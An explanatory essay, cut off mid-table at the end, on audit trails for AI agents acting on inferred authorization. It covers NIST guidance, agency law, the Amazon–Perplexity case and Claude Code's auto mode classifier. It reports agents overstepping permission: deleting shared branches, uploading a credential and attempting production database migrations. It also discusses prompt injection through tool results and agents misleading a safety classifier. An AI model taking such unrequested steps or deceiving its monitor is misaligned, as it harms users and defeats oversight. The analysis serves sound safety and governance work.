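# Audit trails for AI agents that act on inferred authorization

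## What an audit trail records and what inferred permission leaves out

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which a third party can reconstruct who did what, when and with what permission. Banks keep audit trails for payments, hospitals for patient files, and software companies for code changes. These records now also include actions by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Often nobody has approved the particular action. A person states a goal, and the agent infers from the goal, an earlier approval or the context what that person would allow. This is *inferred authorization*. *Explicit authorization* names the action, or a class of actions that someone can check without interpretation. When an agent acts on inferred authorization, the audit trail can record the action completely and accurately without showing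 whether anyone authorized it.

### What the record is for

Computer audit trails are much older than AI agents. *Audit Trails*, a 1997 bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that an event record include the time, the user ID, the program or command that started the event, and the result.

Organizations use audit trails for attribution, which means tying an action to the person answerable for it. NIST adds that people who know their actions are logged are less likely to try to get around the rules. Audit trails also help with detection. In one of the bulletin's examples, a personnel clerk prints far more files than the average user, which may mean that the clerk is selling personal data. After a failure, investigators use the trail to reconstruct what happened, and can often tell an operator's mistake from a software fault. Organizations can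 also use the trail as proof for outsiders, such as auditors or courts, who have no reason to take the organization's word. This requires a trustworthy log, so NIST suggests digital signatures or write-once storage, and notes that legal use may require staff to print and sign the logs daily.

The 1997 bulletin acknowledges that people can misuse access they legitimately hold. Its remedy is to compare what a user did with what is normal or expected. That works for the clerk, who has a defined job and colleagues doing similar work. When an agent acts on a one-line request, the expected result may be known only to the person who typed it. The definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *audit trail* have a similar limit. They cover who accessed a system, which operations the user performed and the order of events, but none of them mentions permission.

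### Four terms and four questions

Permission is a slippery word in computing, and four terms help to pin it down.

- **Authentication** establishes identity. A system checks a password or a key and concludes that a request comes from a certain person, program or agent.
- **Access permission** is the technical ability to reach a system or record. A program often carries it as an *access token*, a digital credential that it presents to a service. The token's *scope* states which operations or data it permits.
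- **Authorization** concerns whether the *principal*, the person or organization for whom the agent acts, allowed the action.
- **Delegation** is the passing of some of a principal's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another.

Some security writers draw these lines elsewhere. An O'Reilly essay, for instance, uses "authorization" for what an agent may access, and delegation for whether a later action legitimately followed from an earlier instruction. The underlying distinction is the same. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) draws it between what an agent can do, which depends on its available tools, and what it may do, which depends on its authorization.

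Anyone who wants to know from a record whether an agent's action was legitimate has four things to find out:

1. Who acted?
2. For whom?
3. With what access?
4. Did what the person said cover this particular action?

For decades, auditors have asked who acted and for whom. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US government manual, calls for enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that took the action "or on whose behalf the actions were taken". Many organizations still cannot do this for agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Better identity systems can narrow this shortfall, which the review calls the attribution gap. The question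 of coverage, last on the list, is harder, as a small example shows.

### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers keep separate lines of work on the same code in *branches*. Some branches exist only on one developer's machine, while others sit on a server the whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, but the agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

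Suppose the server keeps a good log. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields for the action, for whether the actor is an AI agent, for the agent's session and for the person who initiated the event. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists others, among them a fingerprint of the access token and the token's scopes. An invented entry for the deletion, using fields of these kinds, could look like this:

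| Field | Value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Coding agent, marked as an agent | Who acted |
| User and session | The developer who started the session | For whom |
| Token and scope | Valid token, write access to the repository | With what access |
| Action and target | Delete; names of 14 shared branches | What happened |
| Result | Success | What happened |
| (no field) | | Whether the request covered the deletion |

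The entry records a valid user, a valid credential, and an operation that the credential permits. An investigator can use it to answer the first three questions but not the last.

A real log may also be less accurate than this one. Many people run agents under their own accounts, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that an agent set up this way can impersonate its user. The entry would then name the developer instead of the agent, so the investigator would be wrong even about who acted.

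An obvious fix is to store the user's words as well. GitHub has a preview feature that streams the bodies of requests to its Copilot assistant, and a similar record could preserve the developer's sentence. That would rule out the possibility that the agent invented the task. But the investigator still could not tell from the sentence whether "branches" included the shared ones, whether "old" meant unused for a month or for a year, or whether the developer was thinking of colleagues' work at all. To decide whether the agent had permission, the investigator needs a rule for interpreting the sentence. Courts apply the law of implied authority to human agents, and Anthropic has built a classifier that makes a similar judgment before the command runs.

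### Why ordinary software rarely raised the question

With most software, a human has fixed each step in advance. When a developer clicks a delete button beside a branch name, the click both gives the instruction and identifies the target. When a script deletes branches every night, it follows a rule that a programmer wrote, such as "merged more than 90 days ago", and an auditor can check the deletions against that rule. Surapani and colleagues contrast agents with conventional service accounts, which belong to programs. A service account runs a stable program against predefined resources, whereas an agent turns a goal into operations and chooses among its tools as it goes.

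The choice of route matters because two routes to the same goal can need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the hosted one discloses the records to another party, and permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to transmit it. So a finished task, such as the cleanup the developer asked for, is poor evidence that the agent stayed within its permissions.

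An employee told to "clean up old branches" has to interpret the instruction, just as an agent does. But the employee is personally accountable for a bad interpretation, and the log records who made the choice. When an agent acts, the accountable person in the log did not choose the step and may not have known about it.

A similar failure has occurred in ordinary software. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked only that the compiler could write there. The compiler held authority from two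 sources, its user and its own license, and had "no way to keep them apart". This is the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. Surapani and colleagues describe how it threatens agents. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, one email contains text requesting a payment, and a sub-agent with a valid credential pays. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but it cannot determine that the instruction came from the email rather than the user. Nobody attacked the agent that deleted the branches, but a log entry with the same fields would look equally regular in both cases.

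### Making the permission explicit

If the trouble is that permission stays in someone's head, one response is to get it onto paper first. Surapani and colleagues sort delegation along two axes. It is *implicit* when a system infers the authority from an instruction or from the context of the session, and *explicit* when the delegation produces a concrete artifact, such as a token or a policy decision. It is *scoped* when it constrains things like resources, operations, time and purpose, and *unscoped* when it gives the agent general authority to reuse from task to task. Applied to the branches, the combinations could look like this:

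| | Unscoped | Scoped |
|---|---|---|
| **Implicit** | "Clean up old branches", to an agent with the developer's full access | "Delete only my merged local branches", in a chat message that no system enforces |
| **Explicit** | A token with write access to every repository, valid for any task | A stored grant to delete six named branches before the end of the day |

An auditor can inspect the broad token in the bottom-left cell, but it proves little beyond access permission. Surapani and colleagues want agents to move toward explicit, scoped delegation, recorded in what they call an *authorization envelope*. The envelope sets out the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of further delegation for one task. An auditor can then check coverage by seeing whether the envelope lists the deleted branch.

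It is unclear who should write the envelope. A developer who could name the six branches has already done most of the work that the agent was supposed to take over. If a model drafts the envelope from the original sentence, the inference has only moved to an earlier step, and the log now contains an envelope that the developer may never have read. According to Surapani and colleagues, nobody has a good way to represent a task in natural language so that a service can evaluate it without trusting the model that produced the representation. Zhou and Zhang add that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, because the agent has to explore before it can determine what the task requires. A tight envelope will block some of that useful exploration, while loosening it moves the agent back toward the unscoped column.

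### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are the usual tool for making records hard to dispute. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that key and that the message hasn't been altered since. Signatures support *non-repudiation*, evidence that stops a party from credibly denying an act.

Surapani and colleagues split non-repudiation into two levels. *Key-holder non-repudiation* proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and existing methods achieve it reliably. *Intent non-repudiation* would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. That remains an open problem because the model gets from the approved task to the final action by probabilistic reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record. In the branch case, the developer could sign the request and the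 agent could sign the delete command. Both signatures would verify, but the investigator couldn't tell from them whether the developer meant to include the shared branches.

They think more cryptography will not close this gap, and they see two other ways to do it. One is a formal proof that the action falls within the original instruction, but that requires an instruction with a precise meaning, and "old branches" does not have one. The other is to ask the human before any consequential action, which looks more practical, provided that the prompt displays the operation and its targets. A prompt that only asks "Allow this action?" doesn't tell the person what they would be approving. A confirmation that lists the 14 branches would turn inferred authorization into explicit authorization, but only if the developer read the list. NIST warns that agents which ask too often condition their users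 to click "allow" by reflex, in which case the logged approval proves little more than that the user clicked.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents can log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof form, and how to link those actions to a human's authorization. Their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The comment period closed in April 2026, and the center planned to finish the project with a practice guide built on working examples. In November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), included a summary of the comments but still listed the project as soliciting more.

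## Implied authority in the law of agency

The law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another, has a rule for interpreting an instruction like "clean up old branches". It developed around employees, brokers and attorneys, whose instructions were rarely complete. US courts often take the rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement isn't a statute, but a federal appeals court has applied this one as the federal common law of agency, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018).

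### What the agent may reasonably believe

Under Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* when, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the action, based on the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct. A developer who wanted only local branches deleted, but gave no sign of it, can't rely on that unspoken intention alone to show that the agent lacked authority. If nothing the developer said or did supported the deletion, the agent lacked authority even if the developer is later pleased with the result.

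Section 2.02, reprinted in full in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends an agent's actual authority beyond the words of the instruction to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. Lawyers call this *implied authority*. For example, a driver hired to carry a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, even if nobody mentioned gasoline.

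Implied authority has limits, and a single document can contain some terms that fall within them and others that don't. In one of the casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase agreement for them. But if the seller once bullied Paul at school and has slipped in a clause that sends Paul's claims over the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign that agreement. Similarly, in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement inside a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney lacked authority to do so. Software agents that accept a website's terms to make a purchase risk the same mistake, because one click can complete the purchase and also concede something the purchase didn't require.

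Section 2.02 also covers ambiguous instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's *fiduciary duty*, the obligation to act loyally for the principal's benefit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the usual sources of implied authority as the parties' conduct, the agent's position, custom, and whatever is reasonably incidental to an express grant. Under a Restatement comment that DeMott quotes in *Ratification*, whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and acquiesced in them is also relevant.

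A court could read "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on the shared server, or it could decide that the phrase doesn't go that far. A colleague who knew that the server held other people's work would probably not take the phrase as permission to delete it. The same colleague might take it that way if the team pruned the server every month and the developer had watched the agent do it twice without objecting.

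An agent has less room to infer authority in some matters. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent needs the principal's consent to do something that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty, such as buying from itself on the principal's behalf. That consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course. Accounting rules similarly distinguish between general and specific authorization by management. An agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, which matters for software agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Authority can also lapse without being revoked, once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An explicit revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so an investigator needs to know both when the principal sent the message and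 when it arrived.

### What third parties may believe

A principal can owe money on a deal that the agent had no permission to make. *Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct, not just the agent's. If a company tells a travel agency that an assistant handles its bookings, the agency may rely on that, even if the company has privately limited what the assistant may book. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the company withdraws the assistant's permission without telling the agency, the agency may continue to rely on what it was told.

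In an audit trail, proof that a transaction binds the company doesn't prove that the agent had permission to enter into it, because apparent authority can be enough to bind the company. Evidence of actual authority comes from what passed between the principal and the agent, while evidence of apparent authority comes from what the principal conveyed to the third party.

### Approval after the fact

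Principals can also adopt an unauthorized act afterward through *ratification*, which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, considers ratification one of the more demanding forms of consent in agency law. The principal must know all the material facts, and the approval must identify the conduct it covers. An open-ended approval is ineffective, and ambiguity counts against ratification.

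DeMott illustrates the point with *Siener v. Zeff*, in which an attorney settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court would not find ratification without further investigation of the facts, because nothing the client had signed indicated that accepting the reimbursement would approve the settlement.

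According to DeMott, a principal who merely says nothing after learning of the agent's act hasn't consented to it. But a court may infer consent where past dealings make silence meaningful, or where the principal knowingly keeps the benefit. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, uses stricter wording, requiring "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. On either view, a user who types "thanks" under a message reading "Task complete" has ratified very little, because the message left out the relevant facts.

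Ratification is also weak evidence of what the principal wanted earlier. DeMott compares it to an option, since the principal decides after seeing how prices have moved. The principal may also ratify only to avoid a larger loss. An audit trail should date earlier permission and later approval separately, because merging them would make an unauthorized act look as if it had been authorized from the start.

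### A non-refundable fare

In a hypothetical case, a manager tells a human assistant, "Arrange my trip to the Lisbon conference. I need to be there by Tuesday night." The assistant pays $640 for a non-refundable ticket, although a refundable one was available for $1,150. The organizers then postpone the conference by a week, and the manager says that nobody approved a non-refundable fare.

The assistant had implied authority to buy a ticket because the trip requires one. Whether that authority covered a non-refundable fare depends on facts outside the instruction, which the audit trail would have to record.

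| What the record must hold | A possible entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's words | The full request and its date | Covers a ticket to Lisbon, but leaves the type of fare open |
| Custom and earlier dealings | A company policy of buying the cheapest fare; five earlier non-refundable tickets that the manager saw and accepted | Supports the purchase |
| Contrary instructions | A message from March: "Keep my flights refundable" | Counts heavily against the purchase |
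| What the agent knew at the time | An email warning that the date might move, which the assistant opened an hour before buying | Weakens the case for the purchase |
| Later acceptance | "Fine, keep it", in reply to a message that set out the fare conditions and the new date | Ratifies the purchase, even if the assistant lacked authority |

The order of these entries can change the result. The March message shows the assistant what the manager wants, so it should outweigh a general company policy. But if the manager accepted three non-refundable tickets after March, the assistant could reasonably think the preference had lapsed.

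Contrary instructions pose a particular problem because the investigator may need to establish that there were none, and a log that preserves sent messages can't rule out an unrecorded spoken remark. Even if every log entry is complete, someone must still judge what a reasonable assistant would have concluded.

### Whether a program can be an agent

It is doubtful whether software can hold reasonable beliefs or consent to work for someone, as a human assistant can, and the prevailing legal view is that software isn't an agent at all. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a machine or program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent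 consensus.

There are substantive reasons to doubt that agency law fits AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control, which software does not. The definition of actual authority also depends on what the agent "reasonably believes", which seems to presuppose a mind. Among the skeptics quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, Bellia argues that treating bots as agents with actual authority would produce a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Bayern thinks agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms".

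Principals can often escape liability for acts outside an agent's actual and apparent authority, but if the program is only an instrument, its acts look more like the user's own, and the user will find it harder to argue that the program exceeded its authority. Ratification is also harder. In the 2018 case about unlawful text messages, the court held that four companies could not have ratified the acts of a marketer that was not their agent and did not purport to be. On a strict reading, a user could not ratify an act by a mere tool either, though the user's later approval would still be useful evidence.

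Some scholars reject the consensus. *Governing AI Agents* notes that the Restatement cites only one article for its position, and names Chopra and White, and Scherer, among those who challenge it. It also raises a possible compromise that treats agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine to more autonomous systems. Others borrow the doctrine without claiming that it binds. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that applying agency law directly isn't the best way to understand or manage these systems, and instead uses it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet.

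The borrowed version of the doctrine suits audit trails fairly well, because much of section 2.02 is objective. An investigator can work out what a reasonable person with the same information would have taken the instruction to mean, without deciding whether a model believes anything. Part of that information is easier to recover for a model than for a human assistant. An operator can store the exact text the model received before it acted, which shows whether the organizers' email was included, whereas a human assistant has to remember. The analogy is weaker on loyalty, because the Restatement reads instructions in light of a duty that the human agent accepted. A model can write an explanation of its choice, but that explanation isn't testimony from someone who owed the user a duty.

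US law on electronic contracts avoids the problem of belief. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that states can adopt, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The label is misleading, because an electronic agent here is an automated program and needs no consent or fiduciary duty. So the airline and a traveler's booking program could form a binding contract for the Lisbon ticket while the traveler slept. Neither party could object to the contract merely because no person had reviewed it, but the rule doesn't establish that the traveler wanted a non-refundable fare. Who bears the loss on a disputed consumer payment is a separate matter.

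*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) finds some guidance in the Act and proposes adding a verifiable chain of authority, so that outsiders can check when and under what conditions a user authorized an AI system and rely less on appearances. An airline could check whether a traveler had set a limit on fares, for example, but the chain would help much less if the traveler had only said "arrange my trip".

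### When the service objects

Agency law concerns what a principal allows an agent to do. The operator of the website where the agent acts may disagree about what the agent may do there, as the litigation between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity illustrates. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on a user's instructions. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

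Amazon told Perplexity before the release of the Comet browser that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law.

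In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traced the ruling to *Power Ventures*, an earlier case involving Facebook, and to the principle that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when its users have consented.

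The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on August 4. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's servers never communicate with those computers directly. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose users to criminal liability.

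The ruling doesn't make the user's permission sufficient. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court never decided whether Perplexity had acted without authorization, since it had already found that Perplexity did not access the store. The court also left tort claims open and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the opinion narrow. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on the same post where the opinion leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing the store, Amazon might bring its claims against them.

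Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing. Both moves rely on contract law. Muse users who tried to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

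To assess that complaint, an investigator would need more than a complete record of the user's request. They would also need the terms in force on the day, any notice from the service that it didn't allow agents, and evidence of how the agent identified itself. If an agent presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, the store's log may show only a customer shopping.

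## Claude Code's auto mode, which judges what the user authorized

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. It originally asked the user before nearly all of these actions. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews a proposed action and decides whether the user authorized it. If the classifier allows the action, Claude Code runs it without asking the user. So the classifier has to answer, before the action runs, the same question that someone investigating the deleted branches would face afterwards.

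Anthropic wanted to reduce *approval fatigue*, the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about. Some developers had switched the prompts off, which was also risky. Besides the branch deletion, Anthropic's internal incident log included an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted migrations (structural changes) on a production database. Anthropic calls such actions *overeager*, meaning the agent pursues the user's goal but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved.

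### How an action reaches the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code goes through these steps in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. **Permission rules.** A user or an organization can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. A rule allowing "npm test", which runs a project's tests, lets that command run immediately. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost any code, such as one permitting every Python command.
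2. **Reading files and editing the project.** Claude Code can read files and edit the project folder without review, apart from some protected files such as its own settings. Developers can check the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. **The classifier.** It reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

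An allow rule is explicit authorization, because anyone can check whether a command matches it, but it may cover more than its author intended. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive argument that nobody anticipated, and offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and clears most of the false alarms. Both stages must evaluate what a command would do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

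Anthropic wrote the classifier's rules in ordinary English and gave them an order of precedence. Some prohibitions are absolute, including the built-in one on sending private data to outsiders. A listed exception or an explicit instruction from the user overrides the others, such as those on deploying to production and *force-pushing*, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server.

### What counts as permission

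Auto mode starts from the user's request and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that deletion because the agent had chosen the job itself, and the job could have belonged to someone else. It would also stop an agent from searching configuration files for other credentials after a login error.

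Users can clear many of these blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, for example, because it doesn't name the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user grants a standing permission.

Auto mode is stricter than the law of implied authority because many incidental steps depend on written exceptions. For example, the defaults let the agent install software that the project already lists as a requirement, much as implied authority lets a hired driver buy gasoline. But Anthropic wrote the defaults for all its users, so they reflect what developers usually accept rather than what a particular developer said. Organizations and individual developers can add their own exceptions, and a developer's exception can override one of the organization's softer prohibitions. An investigator would need both the organization's rules and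 the developer's to understand why the classifier allowed an action.

Users can also restrict the agent in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until that person lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to make room for new material. If that removes the message, the restriction can be lost. An investigator with the full transcript might then find a clear prohibition that was missing from the classifier's input.

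### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and the project's standing instructions, which developers keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and, with few exceptions, tool results.

Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent could use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Tool results, such as web pages or files, may contain *prompt injection*, text that an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. A separate filter scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

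Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the explanations and tool results, it performed worse on the overeager actions. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The chosen design makes it harder to tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up. In the Lisbon example, the organizers' email would have been a tool result, so a classifier built this way wouldn't have received the warning that the date might move.

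Organizations can supply some of the missing context by attaching short notes to tool results. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat most of these notes as unverified and to check any claim of consent against the user's own messages. An exception is that an application that embeds Claude Code can relay a statement from the user during a live session, and the classifier may accept it as evidence of what the user wants. The audit trail would then also need the application's record of what the user said.

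### When a sub-agent does the work

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a *sub-agent*, which works in a separate conversation where the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the main agent had decided on its own to delete the shared branches, the request would appear authorized to the sub-agent.

The classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It then checks the sub-agent's actions in the usual way and reviews all of its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the sub-agent's report, with a security warning attached. The warning may prevent further damage, but it can't undo a deletion. The sub-agent's conversation alone gives an investigator poor evidence of permission, because the "user" in it may be another model.

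### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published the results of testing auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
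| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by removing most of the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is nine of the 52 actions, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

The share of blocked actions that were really unauthorized depends on how common overeager actions are, as well as on these rates. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten overeager ones and let two through. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so most of the blocks in that log would be mistakes.

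Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In others, it relied on the user having approved a similar action once before. Anthropic writes that the classifier "finds approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether the consent extends to the action's full consequences. Anthropic hadn't managed to fix this by changing the prompt without doing more harm than good. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that risky actions could get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

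Models can do much better when the permission itself is clear. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight other guardrail setups on operations such as refunds and code deployments. It kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission, so that a grant might be active in one version and revoked in another. Two of the eight setups judged all 160 test cases correctly. The other six made errors, and one allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. The test didn't include auto mode, and its cases came with written policies and grants whose scope and status a model could check. A request like "Clean up the PR" has no stated scope, so even a very capable classifier has to guess part of what the user authorized.

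### How often people are wrong

Human approval is also unreliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, but a controlled study gives stronger evidence.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but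 only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers protecting their own code. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic was also studying its own product. More importantly for authorization, the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The study therefore measured whether people and the classifier noticed danger, rather than whether they could judge consent, which is what the classifier had mostly failed at in March.

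Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged all of them. A model rated how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

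Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and developers who use auto mode may give it different work. The grading is another weakness, because a model had to judge how explicitly the user had requested an action, which is close to the judgment the classifier often got wrong.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of the requests. Some of the rejections surely concern the design of the code rather than permission. Still, users who reject plans this often are probably reading them, so an approved plan is better evidence of consent than an approved permission request.

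Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for the same plans in most of its other Claude apps the following week. The published safety data covers only Claude Code, where users can undo many mistakes through version control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

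### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to go beyond those limits. Only these requests need the review.

According to OpenAI, the reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if there is a "sufficient level of user authorization". The permission required therefore depends partly on the risk, so an approval doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer found clear consent.

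Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review using 720 prompt-injection attacks. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on Claude models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the gap probably comes from the underlying models. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The comparison provides little evidence of how well either reviewer interprets an honest but vague request.

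### What the logs keep

Organizations can export a record of Claude Code's activity to their own monitoring systems. For each permission decision, Anthropic logs the tool, whether the decision was to accept or reject, and one of six sources:

| Logged source | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
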